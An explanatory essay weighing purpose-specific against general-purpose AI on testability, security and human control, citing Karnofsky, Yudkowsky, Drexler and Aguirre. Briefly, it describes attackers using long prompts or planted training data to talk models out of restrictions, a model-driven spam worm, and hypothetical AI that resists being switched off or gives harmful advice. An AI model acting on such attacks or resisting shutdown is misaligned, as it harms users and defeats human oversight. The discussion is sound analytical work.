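# Purpose-Specific AI Tools or General-Purpose AI: The Case for and Against Each

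## Two ways of deciding what an AI system is for

Developers build a purpose-specific AI tool to do one defined job, such as reading handwritten digits or predicting the shape of a protein. People can direct a general-purpose system to many jobs, usually by typing an instruction in ordinary language. Researchers, companies and public bodies disagree about which deserves priority, and the disagreement has sharpened since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

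One side favours purpose-first development, in which a developer chooses a beneficial task, writes a specification (a testable statement of what the system must and must not do), and only then builds and tests the system. The other side defends capability-first deployment, in which a developer builds a general capability, then adds it to products wherever that is cheap or profitable.

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are general-purpose. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as the most capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts a system as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so. It excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

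### How developers make each kind of model

In the 1990s, a group at AT&T worked on reading handwritten digits for the US Postal Service and for banks, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building task-specific systems that suits this kind of job. Developers collect example inputs, here images of digits, and label each with the right answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on examples they held back. The result is a specialised model, also called narrow AI, which is trained to do one defined task or a small family of tasks. If a bank later wants to detect forged signatures, its engineers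 will usually gather new labelled examples and start again.

Developers train a general-purpose model without first choosing a job of this sort for it. They use a very large body of text and train the model to predict either words that have been hidden or each next word from the words before it. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. According to Wang and colleagues, a model trained this way forms an internal representation of language, and that representation makes it usable for tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers call it transfer when training on one task improves performance on another.

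People then adapt the model to what they want by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on data for a particular task, which changes its internal numbers. Prompting means writing an instruction, such as a request to summarise a letter in three sentences, and leaves those numbers unchanged. A firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer need not know how the firm plans to use it. The people who make a general model therefore often do not know the people who decide what it is for.

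### The case for naming the purpose first

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that would match or surpass people across most intellectual tasks. They argue that pursuing it lets researchers put off decisions that somebody must eventually make. They call the result "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck select goals with little scientific, engineering or social merit. Their examples are OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work" and the chase for top scores on popular benchmarks. When discussing communities that have no say in the goals of AI research, they cite press reports that OpenAI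 and Microsoft had privately agreed to tie the term AGI to $100 billion in profits, a target that gives engineers no information about what a hospital or a school needs.

Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of that paper's authors in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, put the argument in practical terms for policymakers, saying they should ask what specifically the technology ought to be useful for and what somebody must demonstrate before claiming that it is. She had earlier worked at an assistive technology company, where the goal was to help people and AGI was not a consideration.

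In its strongest form, the claim is that a benefit always goes to somebody who is trying to do something. Until a developer names that person and the task, nobody can collect the right data or choose a test that the system might fail, and nobody will notice that a simpler product would work better. If the developer leaves the purpose open, whoever can extend the product most cheaply will soon decide it.

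A team could accept this claim and still choose a general model after naming its task and comparing the options. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Needs Fit-for-Purpose Applications Not Large Models Says Expert*, Sushant Kumar, founder of Kalpa Impact, also puts purpose first, followed by the scale of the model and the data it needs. His examples include tools that Indian farmers use to detect pests. However, he expects a smaller model to be the right choice most of the time, and compares using the largest ones to driving a racing car on a daily commute.

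Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about the goals of research, so applying their argument to products takes a further step. Blili-Hamelin also said in the interview that the problems the paper lists under bad science, including poorly specified goals, all exist independently of AGI, though the term's vagueness makes them worse. Dropping the term would therefore not by itself give anyone better goals.

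Other advocates of narrower systems want to preserve human control. They favor what many call Tool AI, which Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes as AI that "remains a human tool". They contrast it with powerful autonomous agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

### The case for building the capability first

The rival claim rests on the low cost of adding new uses once a general model exists. Relins and Birks (2026) describe this clearly in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, although they want police forces to pause their use of such models. The same model that drafts an email can summarise a witness statement or sort referrals about vulnerable people, and almost the only expense of each new use is writing the prompt. Economists use the term economies of scope for the savings a firm makes by using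 one shared asset to make several products.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, liken this change to the arrival of steam power, which made mechanical work cheap, and of semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap. When a general input falls in price, people begin to use it for things that were not worth doing before. A purpose-first developer should find this part of the argument the hardest to answer. A team that funds only the tasks it can name in advance will miss needs that are too small or unusual to justify a project, and those needs may add up to a great deal. Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools where they are viable, but concede that in many cases such tools will not be, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high.

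*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) opposes generality but also presents a statistical argument for it, based on Stein's paradox. When an analyst estimates three or more unrelated averages from noisy data, a procedure that uses all the data together can achieve a smaller expected total squared error than separate estimates do, whatever the true averages are. This is a reason to pool data even across unrelated subjects. However, the guarantee covers only the total error. The estimate of any single average may get worse, so a buyer who cares about one task cannot rely on it. The paper adds that pooling may take far more computing power and can draw in private or deliberately corrupted data.

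Defenders of capability-first deployment also argue that a developer who gives up general models loses customers and revenue to rivals who keep selling them. If so, one firm's restraint does little to change what people use, because they can buy similar products from its rivals.

However, a new use costs more than its low price suggests. Hasan and colleagues argue that the simplicity users enjoy moves complexity to the people who run the infrastructure, check compliance and catch errors in high-stakes work. An organisation may spend almost nothing on writing a prompt but a good deal on making its results dependable.

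### Three choices in four systems

People in this debate often treat three separate decisions as one. A developer chooses what to train a model to do. A product team chooses what its users can ask. Somebody also decides that a given use is worth having, for reasons that may or may not concern the people it affects. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor from Google's DeepMind, is narrow in both design and use. Its developers picked one scientific problem, how chains of amino acids fold into three-dimensional shapes, and built knowledge of that chemistry into the design before training began. Users cannot ask it for anything else. Al-Ittihad's *روبوتات الدردشة ومخاطر هدر قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic opinion article on chatbots and the waste of AI's potential, credits the system with analysing more than 200 million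 proteins and presents it as the model for the industry. But the article chose an outstanding success, one that won its creators a Nobel Prize, which is little evidence of how the average narrow project turns out.

A hospital might put a general model behind a fixed form. A clinician pastes in the notes of a visit and gets back a discharge summary under set headings, and the screen has no box for any other request. This is a task-specific application, a product that looks narrow to its user but runs on a general-purpose model. Morgan Stanley has a similar tool for financial advisers called Debrief. Hasan and colleagues report that it presents a structured summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records about forty seconds after a client meeting. A user couldn't tell from the hospital's screen whether the tool was chosen carefully, with clinicians stating the need and testing the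 result, or whether the hospital simply bought what a salesman showed it.

An open chatbot such as ChatGPT is general both in its training and in what people can ask it, so each user supplies the purpose when typing a request. The user may have a clear purpose, but nobody specified the task beforehand or tested the system on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask what fraction of the public has read ChatGPT's documentation, and link the use of such products for unsuitable jobs to how easy they are to start using.

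An assistant inside existing office software may run on the same kind of model and accept much the same requests, but the vendor decides what it is for. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Microsoft 365 and its Copilot assistant as an example of integration that is profitable because connected products raise one another's value. A local incentive is what a single team or firm gains by adding AI to its own product, whatever the effect on others. Economists call an effect on people outside the transaction an externality. For example, if an assistant makes long emails effortless to write, the sender and the vendor may both be satisfied while the recipients spend much more time reading.

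Incentives can also lead to uses of AI that few people would have chosen. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports on a paper in which the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that technology companies build tools that automate work because they expect businesses to want them, while businesses plan around those tools because they expect no others to be on offer. These expectations reinforce each other, so tools that would help workers do more never find a market. In an earlier piece for the Institute for the Future of Work, Acemoglu wrote that firms were mostly using AI to automate routine clerical tasks, with small gains in productivity. Neither observation depends on the breadth of the model, since a firm can also automate the wrong task with a specialised one.

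### Why "narrow" is hard to define

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that it is hard to sort AI systems by purpose, because the same system's purpose can be described in several ways. A language model that translates messages inside a social network could be said to be for "social media", "translation", or just predicting the next word. If its purpose is social media, the model looks very general, but so does the encryption that protects the messages, since it serves the same network. The model looks extremely narrow if its purpose is predicting the next word, but then so would every chatbot.

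Revenue is no better as a measure of generality. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that it would probably make Google's advertising algorithms count as more general than language models. They settle on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and admit that this is not fully rigorous. The count depends on how finely one divides the tasks, since an open chatbot can be described as offering a single function, turning input text into output text.

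Relins and Birks draw the line somewhere else: "The distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper." If a general model performs any step in a chain of processing, they would treat the whole chain as general when assessing its safety, because their larger concern is the evidence that a bounded task makes available. Wang and colleagues likewise count a general model as general after somebody has fine-tuned it for one prediction task. The European Union's AI Act, as they quote it, defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can competently perform, however its provider brings it to market. (Product law has a separate notion, "intended purpose", for the use that a provider declares.)

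The hospital's form is therefore specialised by El-Mhamdi's count and general by Relins and Birks's rule. Both can be right because they address different concerns. The fixed form limits what a clinician or an intruder can request, but it does not change how the model behind it came to write a false sentence in a discharge summary. A buyer who hears that a product is "narrow" needs to know which of the two senses the seller means.

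Russell would go further. In the McKinsey interview, which predates ChatGPT, he said that "there isn't a whole lot of evidence that narrow AI actually exists". The digit-reading work at AT&T led to convolutional neural networks, which developers have since used to find disease in medical scans and defects on production lines. This is good evidence that narrow projects can yield general techniques. But the digit reader itself read only digits, and each new use of the technique needed its own training and tests.

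The word "general" is just as ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on material absent from training. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. The theorem treats all conceivable problems alike, including those with no pattern to learn, so it does not show that a broad model must do badly on the far smaller set that people care about. The paper's stronger point is that human intelligence is not truly general either, yet people are still useful.

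Evidence can help resolve parts of this dispute, though neither experiments nor better definitions will settle who ought to choose the uses of AI. Researchers can give a specialised model and a general one the same task and compare their errors and costs. They can also find out whether a developer is able to show, before release, where a system will fail. They need to measure separately whether patients, students or workers end up better off, since a model may score well on a test without benefiting its users. The losses from restraint are harder to measure because they consist of the uses that nobody built when a developer held back a general capability, less whatever a competitor supplied instead.

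## The argument that a stated task makes a system testable

A developer cannot show where a system will fail until somebody has decided what counts as failure. Relins and Birks base their case for narrow tools on this point in a July 2026 preprint about policing. They find that four properties recur in official guidance on AI: accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. They argue that the methods for securing all four were developed for tools with one fixed task, and that police forces now apply the same guidance to general models, which have no fixed task. They ran no tests of their own, so the case rests on their reasoning and on other people's experiments.

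### Four properties that depend on a fixed task

Suppose a police force wants a tool that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Its developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, so they must define a right answer before building it and can later use the same definition to count its mistakes. Wang and colleagues explain that this helps evaluators because they know what to measure, can cover the kinds of input the tool will receive, and can repeat one another's tests.

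An officer might ask a general model to summarise the file on a child who may be at risk. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and one with no false sentences could still be dangerous if it left out a hospital visit. Relins and Birks argue that there is no agreed standard for judging this kind of work, so nobody can calculate its error rate. They overstate this a little, because an evaluator can check whether the names and dates match the file. But two experienced social workers might disagree about whether the summary gives the hospital visit enough weight.

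Evaluators who can count errors can also count them separately by ethnicity, sex or age. If the reoffending tool wrongly flags one group more often than another, its developers can look for the cause in the training data and give neglected cases more weight. In free text, the unfairness may lie in the wording, as when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and similar behaviour in another group "distressed". Relins and Birks doubt that anyone could read thousands of outputs closely enough to notice. They also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that language models that passed direct tests of prejudice still associated race with crime and weapons on indirect tests. Bai's team did detect those associations, so people with the right methods can measure bias in a general model, but few police forces employ such people.

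An engineer can explain a score from the reoffending tool by changing one input at a time, such as the offender's age, and watching how the score changes. This can also reveal that a tool relies on an accidental pattern in its data. A general model will produce a written reason for any answer, but Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that such reasons often leave out what determined the answer. A police force that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect the model's internals to find out what did.

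Accountability is easiest when a tool does one part of a decision and a person does the rest. The reoffending tool supplies a number, and an officer adds information the tool could not have had, then decides. A general model supplies the kind of finished analysis the officer would otherwise have written. Relins and Birks argue that an officer who checks this analysis properly must repeat the work, which removes the saving, while an officer who doesn't repeat it isn't really overseeing anything. They are right about omissions, since only someone who reads the whole file can tell what a summary leaves out. But their argument is too strong for the facts a summary does include, because an officer can check each statement in seconds if it carries a page reference.

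### When cost limited the number of tools

Narrow tools were also hard to build. They needed good labelled data, established methods and specialist engineers, and many organisations lacked at least one of these. Relins and Birks argue that this difficulty helped oversight. Police forces ran few systems, each with one function, so auditors and regulators had some chance of keeping up. A study of face matching in one force was also informative for every other force that matched faces. Relins and Birks do not claim that this made the tools safe, and they cite several in criminal justice that were not.

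A general model removes this check, since an officer can start a new use by writing a prompt. Relins and Birks point out that a new use may also become more serious after it starts. For example, a summary of an incident report might begin as an administrative convenience, but a supervisor might later read it instead of the report when deciding whether to escalate a concern about a child. The language model would then influence that decision without anyone having chosen to let it.

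The cost of building specialised AI tools once limited how many regulators had to review, but it kept out good tools as readily as bad ones. A small charity that could never have paid for a specialised model did not benefit from the regulators' lighter workload. The stronger argument is that building a narrow tool forced developers to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors. A team that adopts a general model can skip these steps and still have something that appears to work.

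### Small parts with few permissions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from software engineering. Engineers divide a large program into modules, each of which does one job with a stated kind of input and output. They can then test, replace or repair one module without touching the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Because the function does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and it is now a core part of almost all complex software.

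Engineers who know what a module is for can also work out what access it needs and deny it everything else, which is called the principle of least privilege. A model that drafts replies to emails needs the text of the message and some computing power, but not the webcam, the keyboard, the file system or the internet. If an attacker takes control of the model, the damage is limited to what the engineers allowed it to reach. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a model with few permissions can still do harm if the next part of the system trusts its output. If an email program sends the model's drafts without checking them, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm.

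El-Mhamdi and colleagues make two further points about security:

- A general model accepts long and varied instructions, which gives it a large attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can try to get in. The more text a model can take in at once, the more room an attacker has to talk it out of its restrictions.
- A general model needs training data from across the web, including dubious sources. The usual defence against planted data is to discard examples that look unlike the rest. A photograph of a cat stands out in a collection of handwritten digits, but in a crawl of the web almost everything is unlike everything else.

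They also argue that models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are harder to protect. The leading method for keeping training data private adds random noise to every parameter at each update, so a larger model receives more noise in total.

These arguments do not all favour specialised models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be specialised, as measured by how many things users can ask of it, and still contain trillions of parameters, as some recommendation systems do. Such a system would have the weaknesses they attribute to size, however narrow its job. Engineers can also apply least privilege to any model. They can put a general model inside a module, cut it off from the internet and check its output before anything else uses it. A small specialised model keeps two advantages: a person can look through its training data, and an input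 made only of numbers or pixels leaves no room for written instructions.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want specifications that a machine can check. In many programming languages, a programmer can declare that a function takes a date and returns a whole number. If the code doesn't match the declaration, the compiler, the program that builds the software, reports an error and stops, so the mistake never reaches a user. More elaborate versions of this check can prove much more about what a function does. Learned models are poorly suited to such checks, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this may be why people call a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" when they would call the same errors bugs in other software.

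But the digit reader of the 1990s has the same problem. Nobody can write a formal definition of a handwritten seven, so nobody can prove that a model recognises every one. Newer cryptographic methods can prove that a specific model produced an output, or that its developer trained it only on permitted data, without disclosing the data, but they cannot prove that the output was correct. A buyer who wants to know the error rate of any learned model, specialised or general, has to rely on tests.

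### How many test cases one use requires

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 3,000 cases that are representative of its patients, and the tool makes no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the tool errs at a rate of *p*, its chance of getting all 3,000 independent cases right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

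The general formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, is 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate may still be too high for a tool that handles many cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 0.1%, a tool that handles a million cases would produce about 1,000 errors.

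The hospital may also want the same assurance for each group of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a work on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups such as age bands, each with its own count. Testing a narrow tool to the same limit for each of ten groups therefore takes ten times as many cases. Testing a general system takes many more, since 3,000 clean results on discharge summaries are no evidence about translation or legal advice.

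| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| One use has an error rate below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One use has an error rate below 0.1% in each of ten groups | 30,000 |
| Each of 1,000 uses, taken separately, has an error rate below 0.1% | 3 million |
| All 1,000 uses together have error rates below 0.1% | About 9.9 million |

The last figure is higher because 1,000 separate statements, each with a 5% risk of being wrong, are very unlikely to all be right. To keep the combined risk at 5%, the tester must hold each use to a stricter standard, which takes about 9,900 cases.

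All these numbers are minimums. A single error in 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.16%. A tool with a true error rate of 0.05%, well within the hospital's requirement, would make at least one error in nearly four out of five tests of 3,000 cases. The tester would then need more cases to show that the tool met the requirement.

Self-driving cars show how much testing even a single task can require when failures are rare. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it did no worse, a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. *Driving to Safety* describes this failure-free distance as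 a lower bound.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has now driven nearly that far. It reports over 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The company still has too few miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes, according to the French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

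The Waymo figures also support the case for a stated task. Everyone broadly agrees on what a crash is, so outsiders can check the company's claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, checked them over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports, however, that the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did in Austin. The average over several cities was a poor guide to Austin, even though the cars performed one task in one country.

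### Ways to reduce the number

One reply that defenders of general models make to the figure of 3 million is that errors are not spread evenly, so testers can search for them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. The errors were concentrated in a few versions. On a problem about coloured golf balls, one model made about 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was two sevenths.

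Kim and colleagues used this pattern to test more efficiently. They began with a random sample, noted which values went with errors, and drew more cases with those values in the next round. To correct for this oversampling, they weighted each error by how often ordinary sampling would have drawn that case, divided by how often their procedure drew it. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. In another case, the reduction was less than fourfold.

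A tester cannot simply divide 3 million by 156, because the method needs some errors to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which errors were too rare. Every problem also had a known answer and a known set of variations, so each was the kind of small, fully specified task that purpose-first developers ask for. The experiment shows that a tester can measure a general model very precisely once somebody has specified the task.

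A tester could also use evidence from related tasks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts who have observed no failures include what they already know in their estimate. If a model has summarised letters from 50 hospital departments reliably, a tester has some reason to expect the same in the fifty-first. But two uses must be similar enough for one to be evidence about the other. Relins and Birks think that findings about general models carry over badly between settings, and Wang and colleagues call the link between benchmark scores and real tasks "quite tenuous". Neither group measured how badly findings carry over, so a tester who borrows evidence from a related task has to guess whether the tasks are similar enough.

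The most practical reply is that not every use needs the same level of assurance. A mistake in a birthday poem does almost no harm. A hospital that buys a general model for discharge summaries needs test results only for the 3,000 summaries, provided that its staff cannot use the product for anything else. Only a developer who wants to vouch for every use in advance has to test all 3 million cases, and developers of general models don't usually offer that assurance.

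More test cases do not help, though, when people disagree about what counts as an error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three definitions of failure in a safety test. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds answers to prompts the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. The model Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10%. A buyer comparing the two models first has to choose a definition, based on whether a missing refusal or a useless answer would do more damage in the buyer's setting.

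### Tasks that resist a specification

El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specification, explain why some valuable work is hard to specify. People know how to do many things that they cannot put into words, which economists call Polanyi's paradox after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. For example, an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed.

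Other tasks are too complicated to specify completely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a complete formal specification of a task as a program that can decide whether any other program does the task, and they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest such program. Researchers conjecture that for many ordinary tasks this program would be more than a million lines long. The European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and is still far from a formal specification.

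People also disagree about what they want. Two moderators can read the same post and disagree about whether it is hate speech, and a longer rulebook won't necessarily make them agree. The same problem affects email drafting, translation and content recommendation, which are among the things people most often want from AI.

A purpose-first developer can answer the point about tacit knowledge fairly well. Testing requires people to recognise a right answer, which they can often do without stating the rule behind it. The digit reader's labels served as its specification, although nobody had written down what makes a seven. The nurse's judgement can be tested similarly if the hospital records which patients got worse.

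Labels don't help when the people who provide them disagree. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying a procedure for reaching the answer instead of the answer itself. Many societies have defined who may set punishments and how those people can change the law, though none has defined the correct punishment for every crime. WeBuildAI, a project that allocates donated food, applied the idea to software. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the non-profit that ran the service all had some voting power over who received the food. Each participant could write down a model of their preferences or let the software learn one from their choices.

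This gives people a fair way to settle disputes, and it works equally well for specialised and general models. It does not restore the kind of test that the rule of three requires, because an allocation has no error rate even when everyone accepts it as legitimate. For tasks of this kind, purpose-first development can offer a legitimate decision about what the system should do, but much weaker evidence that the system does it.

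### Passing the test and failing the user

A test result describes how a system performs under the conditions in which the tester collected the cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the biological term hypertelia, which refers to an organ so specialised that it hinders the animal, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. Tools can also become too specialised. A digit reader trained on American envelopes may misread European ones, where people put a bar through the seven. Its 3,000 clean results would still hold for American envelopes but would not show how well it reads European ones.

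Those who prefer general models can fairly say that a broadly trained model has probably seen crossed sevens already. A purpose-first developer can reply that a narrow tool has a known range of inputs, so its operator can watch for inputs outside it and send them to a person. Vendors also revise general models. Relins and Birks point out that an assessment covers one version of a model and doesn't guarantee how the next will perform. A hospital that keeps its own copy of a model can avoid unexpected revisions, but one that rents access often depends on the vendor's timetable.

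A developer can also specify the wrong task precisely. The developer of the reoffending tool wants to predict crime, but police records contain arrests and convictions. If officers patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will have an excellent error rate, but it will rate those residents as more dangerous than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

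Precise measurement can make this worse, because a good score can make a bad target look credible. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who gave general models programming tasks with automatic checks and found that code which passed was often still unfit to use. They present this as a problem with general models, but the automatic check was the kind of fixed, measurable criterion that narrow development relies on, and a specialised coding model could pass it with equally useless code. In another example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that recommendation systems, which they class as specialised, can threaten democracies by amplifying hate speech.

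Advocates of purpose-first development define it to include choosing a beneficial task as well as writing it down, so they can say that a tool that predicts arrests doesn't qualify. They can also say that a written target makes a tool easier to criticize. An outsider who reads that a tool predicts arrests can object at once, but would have little basis for an objection after reading only that an officer asked a chatbot about a suspect. This advantage depends on the developer publishing the target and on somebody having the power to act on the objection.

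### Testing a general model inside one job

If testing depends on a stated task, a buyer can state one and test a general model on it. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to this because, they argue, the harms that arise from how people use a general model appear only when an evaluator looks at the model and its application together. Relins and Birks call evidence about how a general model behaves in specific policing tasks a "concrete and achievable standard", though they think nobody has met it yet.

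*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a measure for bounded tasks called the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, multiplied numbers up to 42 without error but might go wrong with larger ones. The limit can depend on how the request is worded. Across five prompts, it ranged from 26 to 43 for a 14-billion-parameter model in the same family, but stayed at 21 or 22 for a smaller one. A buyer therefore has to test the exact prompt that staff will use, and test again after changing it.

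How easily a system can be tested depends as much on the form of its output as on the model. If a hospital uses a general model to extract the drug and dose from a doctor's notes, each answer is right or wrong, and the rule of three applies as it would to a specialised model. If the same model writes discharge summaries in free text, clinicians have to agree on what makes a summary unacceptable and then read every one. In both cases the sample covers only ordinary use, so testing 3,000 typical referral letters gives no evidence about how the model handles one in which someone has deliberately hidden an instruction.

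The two sides therefore disagree less about what is possible than about what organisations will do. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the patient's notes, checking 3,000 summaries takes 500 hours, while writing the prompt takes an afternoon. A major revision of the model may require repeating the checks. A developer of a specialised model has to gather and label cases before it has a product to sell, and can set some of them aside for testing with little extra work. A team with a general model has a working product from the first day, so a manager who wants to save money can cancel the 500 hours of checking without delaying the launch.

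## The argument that limiting generality keeps AI under human control

A hospital can switch off an unreliable summarising tool, but some advocates of narrower AI worry about future systems that would outthink anyone who tried to switch them off. These advocates disagree about what to withhold from AI to keep it under control, and several would not limit its breadth at all.

### A planner that only gives advice

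In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The Institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. The Institute therefore wanted to design a function that matched human wishes reasonably well. Karnofsky thought any AI of this kind would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the design and found no flaw. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.

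He preferred something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. LessWrong, the forum where he posted the critique, credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single step of the program. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's probable intermediate effects and other actions that scored well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software allowed this separation. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them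 and explain why.

Karnofsky's proposal does not limit what the tool knows. His "tool-AGI" could advise people on almost anything, including how to design a safe agent. His argument therefore gives little support for building a separate model for each job.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He disputed the idea that software naturally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve them. He argued that people notice the few programs that let them decide and overlook the rest.

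Yudkowsky also argued that a tool's recommendations would be hard to explain. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The designers could insist on plans that a user can understand, but then the program would have to predict how the user will react to different explanations and choose among them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from another forum member, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only displays a message that he will soon die whatever he does. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

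The example is far-fetched, but advice can change the world through the people who follow it. It also suggests a reason to limit breadth, which Karnofsky's proposal lacked. Google Maps could not have produced that answer, because it has information about roads and traffic but none about despair. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader added that people would gain most from a superhuman adviser by following complicated plans they didn't really understand. A person's approval offers little protection when they don't understand the plan. Another commenter doubted that a safe tool would be much easier to design than a safe agent, but did not "completely deny" that tools might be safer.

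### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether general ability has to belong to a single machine. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a model in which developers produce many systems that each perform tasks for people. One of the services develops new services, so the collection can keep growing until it covers nearly everything. Some of the systems may be agents, but no single agent has to run the whole collection. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes this as a future in which AI looks much like the AI of the time but works better, and uses Google Translate as an example, since a vastly better translator would still only translate.

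Drexler would give that translator broad knowledge of the world because it improves translation. He argues that developers can keep a system to one task without restricting its knowledge or writing a formal specification. If he is right, a purpose-first developer can build a bounded system even for the kinds of work that El-Mhamdi and colleagues found too complicated to specify.

His report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. It gave little attention to training one large model and adapting it to many jobs, which soon became the usual method and can save developers a lot of money. If a general model costs as much to train as fifty specialised ones and almost nothing to adapt, a developer with a hundred tasks would spend about half as much by choosing the general model.

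Services built on the same model may share a fault, which could then appear in a hospital, a bank and a power company at once. However, only a few firms can afford to train the largest models, so a regulator has fewer firms to inspect.

When Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single technology could translate, summarise and write code. He still thought developers should give AI focused roles, and noted that a general model makes this easier because developers can adapt it to each role. But he also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and was uneasy that a language model could so readily play a power-seeking character.

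### Forbidding only the combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a much narrower restriction. He describes AI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and would encourage developers to build Tool AI instead.

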